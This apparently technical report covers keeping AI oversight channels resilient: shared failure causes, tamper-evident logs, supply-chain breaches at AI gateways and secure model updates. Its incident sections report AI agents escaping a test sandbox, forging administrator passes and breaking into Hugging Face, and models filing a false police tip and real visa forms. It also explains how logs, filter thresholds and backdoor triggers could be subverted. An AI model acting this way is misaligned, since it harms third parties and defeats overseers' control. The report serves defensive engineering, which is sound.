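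**Time source.** Certificates have start and end dates, and many one-time login codes depend on the current time. If a shared clock is wrong, valid certificates can look expired and staff may be unable to sign in. Investigators may also put events from different logs in the wrong order.

**The AI model that does the monitoring.** The faulty file at Cloudflare belonged to a machine-learning system that estimates whether a visitor is a bot. The file caused errors that stopped traffic on newer software. Traffic continued on older software, but every visitor got a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real people. An AI filter for dangerous requests could fail in either way, and the failure is harder to notice when the filter keeps running. Using several models is only a partial solution. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*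 (2026) points out that apparently separate models can share a hidden weakness, misleading context, or a connection to their tools.

Backup channels need as much scrutiny as the main ones. On November 12, 2026, a Windows defect disabled servers that Microsoft used for email, and Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists the chat service Teams among the products affected. Anyone who planned to use Teams when email failed may have lost both. The list also includes Defender, which detects attacks, and Intune, which manages staff devices. The defect appeared only when planned maintenance, busy North American traffic and a shift of Teams traffic onto the email servers coincided. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that Microsoft had encountered the defect before.

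A failure can also spread between components that share no weakness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from common-mode failure, in which one weakness affects several services under similar conditions. A day after the Microsoft outage, a new router at a remote site overwhelmed the network of the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. The agency halted flights nationwide for about five hours (CBS News, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026), and airlines cancelled nearly 20,000 flights (Richardson, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, 2026). Comparing lists of what each component needs would not have revealed this risk, so the engineer also has to ask what each component could do to the others if it misbehaved.

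Repair tools belong on the map for the same reason. In its account of a December 2021 outage, AWS (2021) describes an internal network that hosted monitoring, internal domain names and the service that controls permissions. Problems on such a network can leave engineers without the tools they need to fix it.

### How much a shared component matters

In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several safeguards fail at once. To see why this matters, suppose two oversight channels are each down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down for $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ of the year, or about 53 minutes.

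Now suppose both channels also need a login service that is down 0.1% of the time. That service alone takes out both channels for nearly 9 hours a year. Adding the times when the service works but both channels happen to be down gives

$$0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about 9.6 hours. The login service is ten times as reliable as either channel, yet it makes the joint outage about eleven times as long.

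By the same calculation, money is better spent on making one of the two original channels work without the login service than on adding a third channel behind it. The first change would cut the total from 9.6 hours to about 58 minutes, while the second would cut it only to about 8.8 hours.

Often nobody can list every shared cause of failure. Reliability engineers then sometimes assume that a fixed fraction of each channel's downtime, called beta, comes from causes that hit all the channels together. If each channel is down 1% of the time and beta is 10%, two channels are down together for about 9.5 hours a year. The 10% is a guess, but assuming the channels fail independently means setting beta to zero, which is probably a worse guess.

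Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for groups of components likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance routine or environment. It mostly looks among duplicate parts of a single system, such as the valves on two backup pumps. An overseer has to search more widely, because channels that look nothing alike and are run by different departments may depend on the same login service.

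These calculations cover accidental failures. An attacker who has seen the map, or can guess it, will target the login service at a bad moment, so a good uptime record is a poor guide to the risk of attack.

### Set a limit for each channel

An overseer can't judge from average downtime how much harm an outage will do. Nine hours a year could be one long outage or more than 500 interruptions of a minute each. British financial regulators therefore require firms to set an impact tolerance for each important service. The Financial Conduct Authority's *impact tolerance* definition puts the limit at the point where any further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the financial system. Firms must express it as a length of time, together with any other relevant measure. *Impact tolerances*, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers,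 uses the same measure but bases the limit on the firm's own safety and soundness.

An AI developer that considers only its own losses might tolerate a long gap in monitoring, since customers can still use the model and revenue continues. The longest acceptable gap should instead depend on how much harm could reach the public during that time.

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, adapts the idea in an AI Resilience Framework for financial firms that depend on AI. The framework mainly adds that a tolerance should cover wrong results as well as missing ones. For example, a model that scores loan applications may get steadily worse as the applicants change, while uptime monitoring shows no problem. Shelby recommends regularly testing the model on cases with known answers and setting in advance the threshold at which the firm treats it as having failed. This approach suits oversight well,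 because a filter that misses attacks is at least as dangerous as one that is offline.

Shelby proposes the framework and illustrates it with three stylised cases, but reports no trial at a real firm. Shelby also concedes that errors are hard to detect in a model that a firm can reach only through a supplier's interface. Many customers who rely on a developer's filters have only this kind of access.

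The limits below are illustrative starting points for a large developer and the bodies that oversee it. The monitoring limit assumes that the filters running beside the model keep working. If they stop, the limit should be close to zero.

| Channel | Longest interruption | Treat as failed, even if running, when | Reason for the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 15 minutes without warnings reaching staff | More than 1 in 20 planted test warnings go missing | Recent intruders did much of their work in about this time |
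| Telemetry | 24 hours | Readings disagree with an independent power meter | Staff would miss one daily chip check |
| Updates | 1 hour for an order to suspend, 24 hours for an urgent security fix | Any copy of the model runs a version the developer did not approve | A dangerous model does harm for as long as it runs |
| Incident reports | 12 hours | A test report gets no receipt | This leaves half of California's 24-hour limit for the most urgent cases |
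| Compute verification | 7 days | Evidence fails its signature check or covers too few chips | A large forbidden training run would probably take longer |

The verification limit is the least certain because it depends on the rule. Seven days may be reasonable for a ban on large training runs but far too long for a ban on a particular use of a finished model, since that use could take minutes.

Comparing the limits with the planning levels shows which channels need backups first. Three days without contact, as in level 3, would exceed every limit except the one for verification, and the unreliable weeks afterwards could exceed that one too. For the other four channels, the organisation needs either a way to work without the wide-area network or a rule that restricts the model when time runs out. It has to put whichever it chooses in place, as well as write it into the plan. In Shelby's words,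 "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". If the fallback is a night shift at the data centre, the developer has to hire and train the staff, and recovery exercises should include a night when they run the centre alone.

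## Keep monitoring data and logs trustworthy

A 15-minute limit on missing warnings only helps if staff notice the warnings have stopped. They also need to know whether the records that did arrive are complete and unaltered. The techniques for this are well established and mostly cheap, but they protect a record only after a machine has written it. Anthropic's worst delays in 2026 came from intact records that nobody had examined properly.

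### From the model server to the reviewer

Suppose a user sends a chatbot a request that a filter marks as suspicious. The model server writes a log entry with the time, the account, the request, the answer and the filter's score. A program called a collector gathers entries from many servers and forwards them to a central store, which the developer or an outside supplier may run. Automated systems search the store for patterns, and a reviewer opens the entries they flag. Readings from AI chips travel in much the same way.

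An intruder on the model server is the hardest to deal with, because they can falsify or omit log entries before any protection applies. A full outage of that server does less harm to oversight, since the model usually stops too. A partial failure, in which the logging program crashes but the model keeps answering, is more dangerous.

An intruder at the collector can read, change or drop everything that passes through. In many companies the collector is part of an AI gateway, a program that records requests and passes them to several AI companies' models. In March 2026, the developers of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, disclosed that some customers' filters could cause it to copy secret keys into its logs, where anyone with log access could read them. Their report lists the problem's duration as "unknown".

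When a log collector fails, it can also cut users off from the model, even if nobody intended that. In September, one customer's LiteLLM gateway lost contact with a database while the AI provider behind it was also failing. The gateway kept a record of each failed attempt, and a bug roughly doubled the size of that record with every retry. One process grew to 61 gigabytes of memory, and users got thousands of errors. In April, short database outages froze customers' gateways for 30 to 120 seconds. Automated software treated the frozen gateways as failed and shut them down.

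An intruder who breaches the central store can read everyone's records and may be able to rewrite them. If the store goes offline, entries pile up at the collector, which discards some once it runs out of room. At the last stage, human review, an intruder with a reviewer's login can read private conversations or dismiss warnings. If the review system goes down, the records remain complete but no human can see them.

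### Breaches at gateway and logging suppliers

On October 21, 2026, an attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to publish a version of the gateway that stole passwords and keys. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a key that the company accidentally made public in May. Staff soon noticed the mistake but never cancelled the key. On October 10, the attacker used it to gain an owner's control of all the company's code. The malicious version was available for an hour and 43 minutes on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and for two hours and 40 minutes in a ready-to-run form.

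*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware collected cloud logins, passwords saved in browsers and AI model keys stored in the gateway's database. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The attacker was trying out stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours of the release, but no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

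The stolen model keys matter most for oversight. A thief can use one to send requests straight to the AI company, bypassing the victim's gateway. The victim's log then looks complete but contains none of the thief's requests, which the AI company records under the victim's name. A customer can catch this by comparing the number of requests in its own log with the number on the AI company's bill.

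A breach a year earlier at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, was less serious but took longer to become known. Mixpanel measured how people used the website where OpenAI's business customers manage their accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on November 9 that an attacker had copied some of its data, and it gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no conversations, passwords or keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel but did not say how long the attacker had had access.

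Braintrust, whose service helps companies test and observe their AI systems, warned customers faster. It discovered a breach of one of its cloud accounts on May 4, 2026 and emailed customers the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*. But the account held keys to customers' AI models, so each customer had to replace its own keys, as Paganini (2026) describes in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*.

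Logs can also contain keys. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, discovered in October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the coding tool Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of what Cursor's coding agents had done. Some of those records still contained login details, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Uber, another customer, said its alerts never fired because the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials. Developers should therefore remove secrets from each log entry before it leaves the server, and give each supplier a key that opens only what it needs.

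Some breaches last for months without the supplier noticing. Between July and November 2026, a team at the security company Dragos sent about two million requests to AI services, each containing unique decoy passwords, keys or web addresses. If someone used a decoy, the team knew which request had leaked. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the decoys exposed breaches at three providers. According to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), the earliest breach dated from mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until the team told them. Requests leaked even when they included an instruction not to retain data. OpenRouter, a service that distributes requests among providers, responded by removing three providers and withdrawing 125 connections from its no-retention list. Customers who rely on a promise not to retain data could plant their own decoys, since they have few other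 ways to check it.

The reported harm in these cases was mainly theft and the misuse of stolen credentials. There is much less evidence that attackers rewrite AI monitoring records. Still, an intruder who can read a data store often holds credentials that also allow changes, and someone misusing a model has an obvious reason to alter the records. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 in which three US agencies asked developers to keep tamper-resistant logs.

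### Detect missing entries

The simplest protection is to number the log entries. If a store receives entries 4,101 and 4,103 but not 4,102, entry 4,102 was lost or removed. Numbering doesn't help when entries stop altogether, because a server that has written nothing since 4,103 looks the same as one whose later entries never arrived.

Engineers solve this with heartbeats, short "still alive" messages that the server sends on a schedule whether or not anything has happened. A useful heartbeat includes the number of the latest log entry and the time, so that replayed messages can be detected, and a digital signature to guard against forgery. If the server sends one heartbeat a minute and an alarm goes off after three are missed, staff would learn of a silence in about three minutes, well within the 15-minute limit.

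A program that sends heartbeats can keep running after the program that writes the log has stopped. Heartbeats then continue while the log's entry number stays the same, so the alarm should also go off if that number stops rising during busy hours. A missed heartbeat should normally bring in a human before it triggers any shutdown. LiteLLM's April outages show what can happen when software restarts everything that misses a check.

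### Detect altered entries

A hash chain makes later changes visible by tying each entry to all the entries before it. For entry number $i$, the logging program computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $e_i$ is the entry, $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An inspector who kept a copy of the latest hash will find that it no longer matches.

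The inspector's copy is essential because an intruder who controls the store can edit entry 500 and recompute all the later hashes, which takes minutes on an ordinary computer even for a billion entries. The new chain is internally consistent, so only a hash kept out of the intruder's reach can reveal the change.

Chains are also slow to check. To prove that an entry belongs to a chain of a billion, the operator has to supply data for every later entry, and on average there are half a billion of those. Even with only a 32-byte hash for each, that comes to 16 gigabytes. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this.

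For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the program hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives one hash for A and B and another for C and D. It hashes those two together to get a single value called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the inspector C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector hashes C, hashes the result together with D's hash, hashes that together with the combined hash of A and B, and checks whether the final value equals the root.

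The proof for four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since $2^{30}$ is about 1.07 billion, a log of a billion entries needs 30. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the proof takes

$$30 \times 32 = 960 \text{ bytes},$$

which is under a kilobyte, not counting the entry. An inspector can check it almost instantly without seeing any of the other 999,999,999 entries.

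The root still has to be kept where the intruder can't change it, so the operator can send it every minute to outside witnesses, such as a regulator, a university and a customer. Each witness asks for a similarly short proof that the new tree contains the old one with entries added at the end, then signs the root and keeps it. An intruder can then alter only the last minute's entries without detection. If the witnesses compare roots, they would also notice a dishonest operator showing one version of the log to the regulator and another to customers.

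Browsers such as Chrome already rely on public Merkle-tree logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. With AI logs, a witness would learn nothing about users' conversations, because the root reveals none of the text. The root is only 64 characters long, so someone could read it out over the phone during a network failure. Outside witnesses could also confirm that nobody has altered Anthropic's log of reviewers' access to conversations.

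### Keep intruders out of the archive

Hashes and witnesses reveal damage to logs but don't prevent it. If an intruder deletes the only copy of a log, operators can prove that something is missing but can't recover it, so the archive needs its own protection.

A one-way link, also called a data diode, is a connection whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the link runs from the model servers to the archive, an intruder on the servers cannot read the stored logs or see whether an attempted attack has worked, and an intruder in the archive cannot use the link to reach the model. An intruder on the servers can still send false log entries, or malformed ones meant to crash the receiving software.

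Because nothing can travel back along the diode, the archive cannot acknowledge what it receives. The sender therefore has to transmit everything more than once or add spare data for repairing errors. If an entry still goes missing, staff need another way to request it. Orders to suspend a model also need their own line.

Most organisations should start with separate credentials, which are the cheaper option. The model server's key should let it add log entries but not read or delete them, and a reviewer's login should allow only reading. Deleting entries early should require two people from different departments. Anyone who signs the log's roots should keep the signing key on a different machine from the archive.

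LiteLLM's two compromises in 2026 show how such a separation fails. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that in March, every step of building and publishing the software shared one environment, which also held long-lived publishing keys. When an attacker compromised a security scanner used in one step, the scanner could read the keys for the other steps. The two malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes, yet they may have exposed credentials at more than 2,500 organisations, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026).

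LiteLLM then began to isolate the steps and replace the long-lived keys. By October, a release normally needed an engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. But that week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish a release, and the attacker had stolen two engineers' access tokens. Requiring two approvals gives little protection if one attacker can supply both. Keeping the physical device would have made the attack harder, although Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker also had an owner's access and could have turned that requirement off. No one should therefore be able to change an archive's rules alone or remotely.

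### Store logs on site while the connection is down

If the connection to the archive fails, the site has to keep its own entries until it returns. Suppose a service writes 50 gigabytes of logs a day, which is about five million exchanges of 10 kilobytes each. A buffer for 14 days needs

$$50 \times 14 = 700 \text{ gigabytes},$$

which fits on one ordinary drive, with a second drive for a copy. Covering all of level 3, up to 24 days, would take at most 1.2 terabytes. The equipment is so cheap that there is little reason to economise on it.

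Sending the backlog takes longer than people may expect. At 100 megabits a second, 700 gigabytes needs

$$\frac{700 \times 10^9 \times 8}{100 \times 10^6} = 56{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or nearly 16 hours. New entries keep arriving in the meantime, which brings the total to a little over 16. If security fixes and other urgent traffic leave only a fifth of the line for logs, the backlog takes more than four days to clear. The site should send warnings and the latest root first, followed by the entries that filters flagged and then everything else.

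A buffer also creates a new target, because it keeps two weeks of users' conversations on one machine. The site should encrypt them so that the machine cannot decrypt them. The buffer needs a fixed size and its own disk, so that it can't fill up the model server as the retry records did at LiteLLM's customer. The site must decide in advance what happens when the buffer is full. Overwriting the oldest entries may destroy the record of how an attack began, while refusing new entries leaves the model running unrecorded. Stopping the model avoids both problems but makes it unavailable.

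### Decide whether to stop or carry on

A system fails closed if it stops when it cannot reach a safeguard, and fails open if it keeps running. The right choice depends on what the system does and which safeguard it cannot reach. Losing a filter that runs beside the model is usually worse than losing contact with remote reviewers, because the filter can block a dangerous answer before anyone sees it. The choices below are suggestions.

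| System | Filter beside the model stops | Filter works, but warnings cannot reach reviewers | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | Stop, or switch to a weaker model | Carry on for 15 minutes, then refuse risky subjects | Most users can wait, and most requests are harmless |
| Coding agent with access to live systems | Stop before the next action | Let it draft code, but block any change to live systems | An action may be impossible to undo |
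| Hospital system that ranks scans by urgency | Return to ranking by hand if staff can cope, otherwise have a doctor check each result | Carry on and keep the logs on site | A delay can harm a patient |

For accidental failures, an operator can compare the cost of running an agent unmonitored with the cost of stopping it. In an invented example, a coding agent has a one in 1,000 chance each hour of doing $1 million of damage that monitoring would have prevented. Running it unmonitored costs $1,000 an hour on average. If stopping it costs $200 an hour in lost work, the operator should stop it.

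This sum is misleading during an attack because the attacker chooses when monitoring fails. Someone planning to misuse a system that is known to fail open has a reason to cut off its monitoring first, so an unmonitored hour may be far riskier than usual. But failing closed lets anyone who can block the logs shut the service down. A hospital can't accept that, but the developer of a coding agent probably can, provided the agent stops cleanly and customers know that it may happen.

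The middle options in the table reduce both risks, because an attacker who blocks the logs gets neither an unwatched agent nor a complete shutdown. These options work only if the rule is enforced at the site, because a central service can't stop a coding agent once the connection is lost. The agent's permission should therefore expire unless someone renews it.

### Someone still has to read the logs

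In 2026, Anthropic learned of several harmful actions by its models long after they happened. On July 18, during a test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and claimed it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and did not pass it on. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip only in late September, about ten weeks later, and told the police in early October. In another case, a practice copy of a US visa form failed to load, so a model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August.

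Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. The company considered an earlier group of incidents more severe. In those, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and reported three incidents on July 30.

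In August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The record of that break-in had existed for about seven months, and a hash chain would have confirmed that it was genuine but would not have helped anyone find it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 90 working years, so an overseer has little choice but to use AI for most of the reading.

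In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges a gap in its monitoring of evaluations that partly explains the delays. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is reasonable for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but it can easily miss a rare one. If reviewers check a random 5% of transcripts, they have a 95% chance of missing any given bad one. Even if there are 20 bad transcripts, the chance of missing all of them is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

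Anthropic has since added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. In Anthropic's own tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the earlier incidents. Blocking an action before it does harm is a better remedy than reading old logs faster. But this approach depends on people taking the alerts seriously, and Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. It also says that monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

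A genuine record can also mislead its reader. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they had written in their reasoning. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew that explanation as too strong. The transcripts accurately recorded what the models wrote, but this was weak evidence of why they acted. An overseer should compare a log with an independent source, such as network records or a supplier's bill, before drawing conclusions from it.

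Model providers' logs miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, because a provider can log only the requests sent to its service. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six sources of information about attackers' use of AI and concludes that providers' logs are the clearest and most detailed. According to the article, attackers will probably switch to open-weight models if those models become about as cost-effective as commercial ones, if filters on commercial models become too strict for their purposes, or if most attacks don't need the best models.

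The shift may have begun, since the FBI reports that users of the ARTEX attack tool mostly connect it to a cheap Chinese model. If they use the model through a Chinese company's service, that company may have logs, but overseers elsewhere probably can't see them. A fall in misuse warnings at an American developer could therefore mean that its safeguards are working or that attackers have gone elsewhere, and the developer can't tell which from its own data. The article recommends three ways to find out: better methods for recognising AI involvement from the traces left on victims' machines, decoy systems that attract AI attackers, and a public-interest exchange where providers and cloud companies combine what each has seen.

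## Deliver model updates and security fixes safely

When the logs show a problem, the fix may be a new filter, corrected weights, a patch for the monitoring software or an instruction to stop accepting a stolen key. All of these arrive as updates, but whoever controls the update channel can also replace the model, its filters and the program that would have reported the change. The malicious LiteLLM release in October reached its victims through the company's normal release system.

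Withdrawing a model is harder than adding one, because the withdrawal can fail if a single copy is missed. In July 2026, OpenAI shut down a family of research models whose agents had broken into another company. It had recorded all work with those models as stopped by July 23, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. A developer therefore needs a current list of everywhere each model runs before it has to stop one.

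### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment through a system for delivering software. They broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the best-known public site for sharing AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents still needed software packages, which OpenAI supplied through Artifactory, a store that fetches packages from outside and provides copies.

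Agents had been misusing Artifactory since May. That month, an agent needed a file that was unavailable, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. In late June, agents discovered that Artifactory accepted a forged administrator's pass with an invalid signature and returned one with a valid signature. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI found the break-in, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

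The next day, agents began reaching the internet again through a different flaw. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. They found login details that its users had left publicly accessible, including 14 sets in one dataset. They also uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets while processing it. A second trick made the servers run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level control in several clusters of machines. By July 13 they had run code on 41 of the programs that process datasets, copied four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

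Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model that sorts the company's security alerts helped flag it, and that AI agents then helped staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The filters on commercial models blocked this analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Any organisation that may have to investigate a breach should install and test such a model beforehand.

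The company told the police and the public about the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its data. It realized the agents were its own on July 20, after an alarm about odd activity on its network led staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. This was 12 days after the agents had reached the internet.

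Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has reported any alteration to the public models. Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and it verified that its own published software was clean. Finding no evidence of tampering is weaker than verifying that something is clean, and the finding about models dates from July 16, when the investigation was still under way. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes how little OpenAI had disclosed by late July, so outsiders at first had to rely mostly on Hugging Face's account.

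OpenAI's later technical report is consistent with that account but adds that the agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. Nobody merged it, and it never reached a release.

One agent tampered with Artifactory, a software delivery system inside OpenAI. It tricked Artifactory into storing a software bundle it chose under the name of a trusted one, so that its target machine in the test would load the bundle and run its code. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so, but a machine that requested the trusted bundle by name could have received the wrong software.

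### What a breached hub could do to its users

An intruder who wanted to harm Hugging Face's users might have targeted the models. The agents confirmed that the accounts behind the 14 exposed logins had permission to write to the site. An intruder could presumably have used that permission to replace whatever the account holders had published, without breaking into Hugging Face.

Someone who downloads an altered model may not notice. An attacker can train a model to behave normally until a request contains a secret phrase, and ordinary testing is unlikely to include that phrase. This is worse if the model is a safety filter, because it would then approve any request containing the phrase. Altered training data could also give the same weakness to future models trained on it.

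A downloaded file can also attack the machine that opens it, as the dataset did on Hugging Face's servers. Some older formats for model weights can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Newer formats such as safetensors avoid this, but they don't protect against altered weights.

Automatic downloads would spread the damage. A company whose servers fetch the latest version of a model at every restart could install a bad one within hours, and deleting that version from the hub would not remove the company's copy. Companies would be safer requesting one exact version by its hash, keeping a copy on site, and accepting a change only if the model's developer has signed it with a key that the hub does not hold. The hash should come from the developer, not the hub's download page.

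### A secure update, step by step

Attackers can exploit the fact that a file with a valid signature may be out of date. In a rollback attack, the attacker delivers an old version that has a genuine signature and a known weakness. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps replaying an old response to the machine's update checks, so the machine never detects that a fix exists.

The Update Framework (TUF), a free design that academic researchers and developers of the Tor anonymity network published in 2010, defends against both attacks. It also divides signing among four roles, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key.

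| Role | What it signs | Where to keep the keys | What a thief could do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline, with several people | Replace all the other keys and take over |
| Targets | The size and hash of each approved file | Offline, with several people | Approve a malicious file, but not deliver it without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
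| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current lists | On a server | Very little |
| Timestamp | A short-lived pointer to the latest snapshot | On a server | Hide new releases |

Suppose a developer releases version 12 of a biology filter. A server in a partner's data centre would install it like this:

1. The server already has a root file, which came with its original software. It looks for a newer one and accepts it only if enough holders of the old root keys, and enough holders of the new ones, have signed it.
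2. It fetches the timestamp file and checks the signature and expiry date. If the version number is lower than the last one it saw, it stops.
3. It fetches the snapshot that the timestamp file points to. If any list has gone back to an earlier version, it stops.
4. It fetches the targets file, checks the signatures and expiry date, and reads the approved size and hash of version 12.
5. It downloads the filter and installs it only if the size and hash match.

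The version numbers stop a rollback at step 2 or 3. A freeze lasts only until the timestamp file expires, so if the file is valid for one day, an attacker without keys can hide a release for at most a day. After that, the server can detect the problem but still doesn't have the fix, so expiry has to set off an alarm. The server also needs a correct clock, or an attacker could make an expired file look current.

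In a level 3 failure, the server cannot distinguish a cut cable from a freeze attack. It should usually keep running the last version it verified, reject anything without fresh signatures, and restrict risky uses once the 24-hour limit for urgent fixes has passed.

The same checks would have caught the swapped bundle at OpenAI, because its hash would not have matched the approved hash. They would not catch a harmful file that the holders of the targets keys had approved. Two people can reduce that risk by building the software separately from the same source code and signing only if their builds are identical.

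### How much protection several keys give

Stolen signing keys can do damage long after a break-in seems to be over. On July 19, agents using another OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used it to forge a new administrator's pass without needing the old accounts.

TUF allows a role to require signatures from several keys. Suppose a role has five keys and any three of them can approve a release. If each key has a 5% chance of theft in a year and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three is

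$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012,$$

or about 0.12%. The three terms are the chances of losing exactly three, four and five keys. With a single key the risk would be 5%, roughly 43 times as high.

But suppose one company manages all five holders' laptops, and there is a 1% chance that a breach there exposes every key. The total risk rises to about 1.1%, nearly ten times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from that company. The LiteLLM attacker stole two engineers' access tokens, which had a similar problem. Key holders should work in different departments and keep their keys on separate devices that don't share a login service or backup.

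Requiring all five signatures would make theft even harder, but it could block an urgent fix. If each holder has a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency, at least three will be available about 99% of the time, but all five will be available only about 59% of the time.

Keys that use the same algorithm also share its weaknesses. On December 2, 2026, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* says the discoveries do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name the algorithms.

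Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the accompanying guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Developers sign a lot of software with two of these curves, P-256 and Ed25519. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, relays security writer Bruce Schneier's report that a source he considers reliable told him P-256 was "broken". Cryptographers use that word for weaknesses that may not yet be practical to exploit. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption but still want businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly.

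An update system needs to switch signature algorithms before the old one is broken. TUF accepts new root keys only if they are signed with the old ones, so anyone who can forge the old signatures can also replace the root keys. A developer can prepare by requiring two signatures on each release, one from an existing algorithm and one from ML-DSA, a newer standard designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms. Standard TUF counts signatures regardless of algorithm, so the developer would have to add this rule.

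### Check the weights that are running

To sign a model, the developer hashes every file in it, lists the hashes and signs the list. The server checks the list before it loads the model. The list should also cover the filters, their settings and the model's standing instructions. If a filter blocks any request that scores above 0.5 for danger, an intruder could nearly turn it off by raising the threshold to 0.99, without touching the weights.

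A check at loading shows only that the server started with the right files. An intruder with administrator access can change the weights in memory afterwards, so the developer should periodically recompute their hash and compare it with a reference value. Serving software often splits the weights among several chips and may store them in a more compact form. The data in memory then no longer match the original files, so the developer needs a separate reference hash for each piece in the exact form the chip uses.

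The computation is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At two gigabytes a second, hashing it takes

$$\frac{10^{12}}{2 \times 10^9} = 500 \text{ seconds},$$

or a little over eight minutes. Eight chips working in parallel would need about one.

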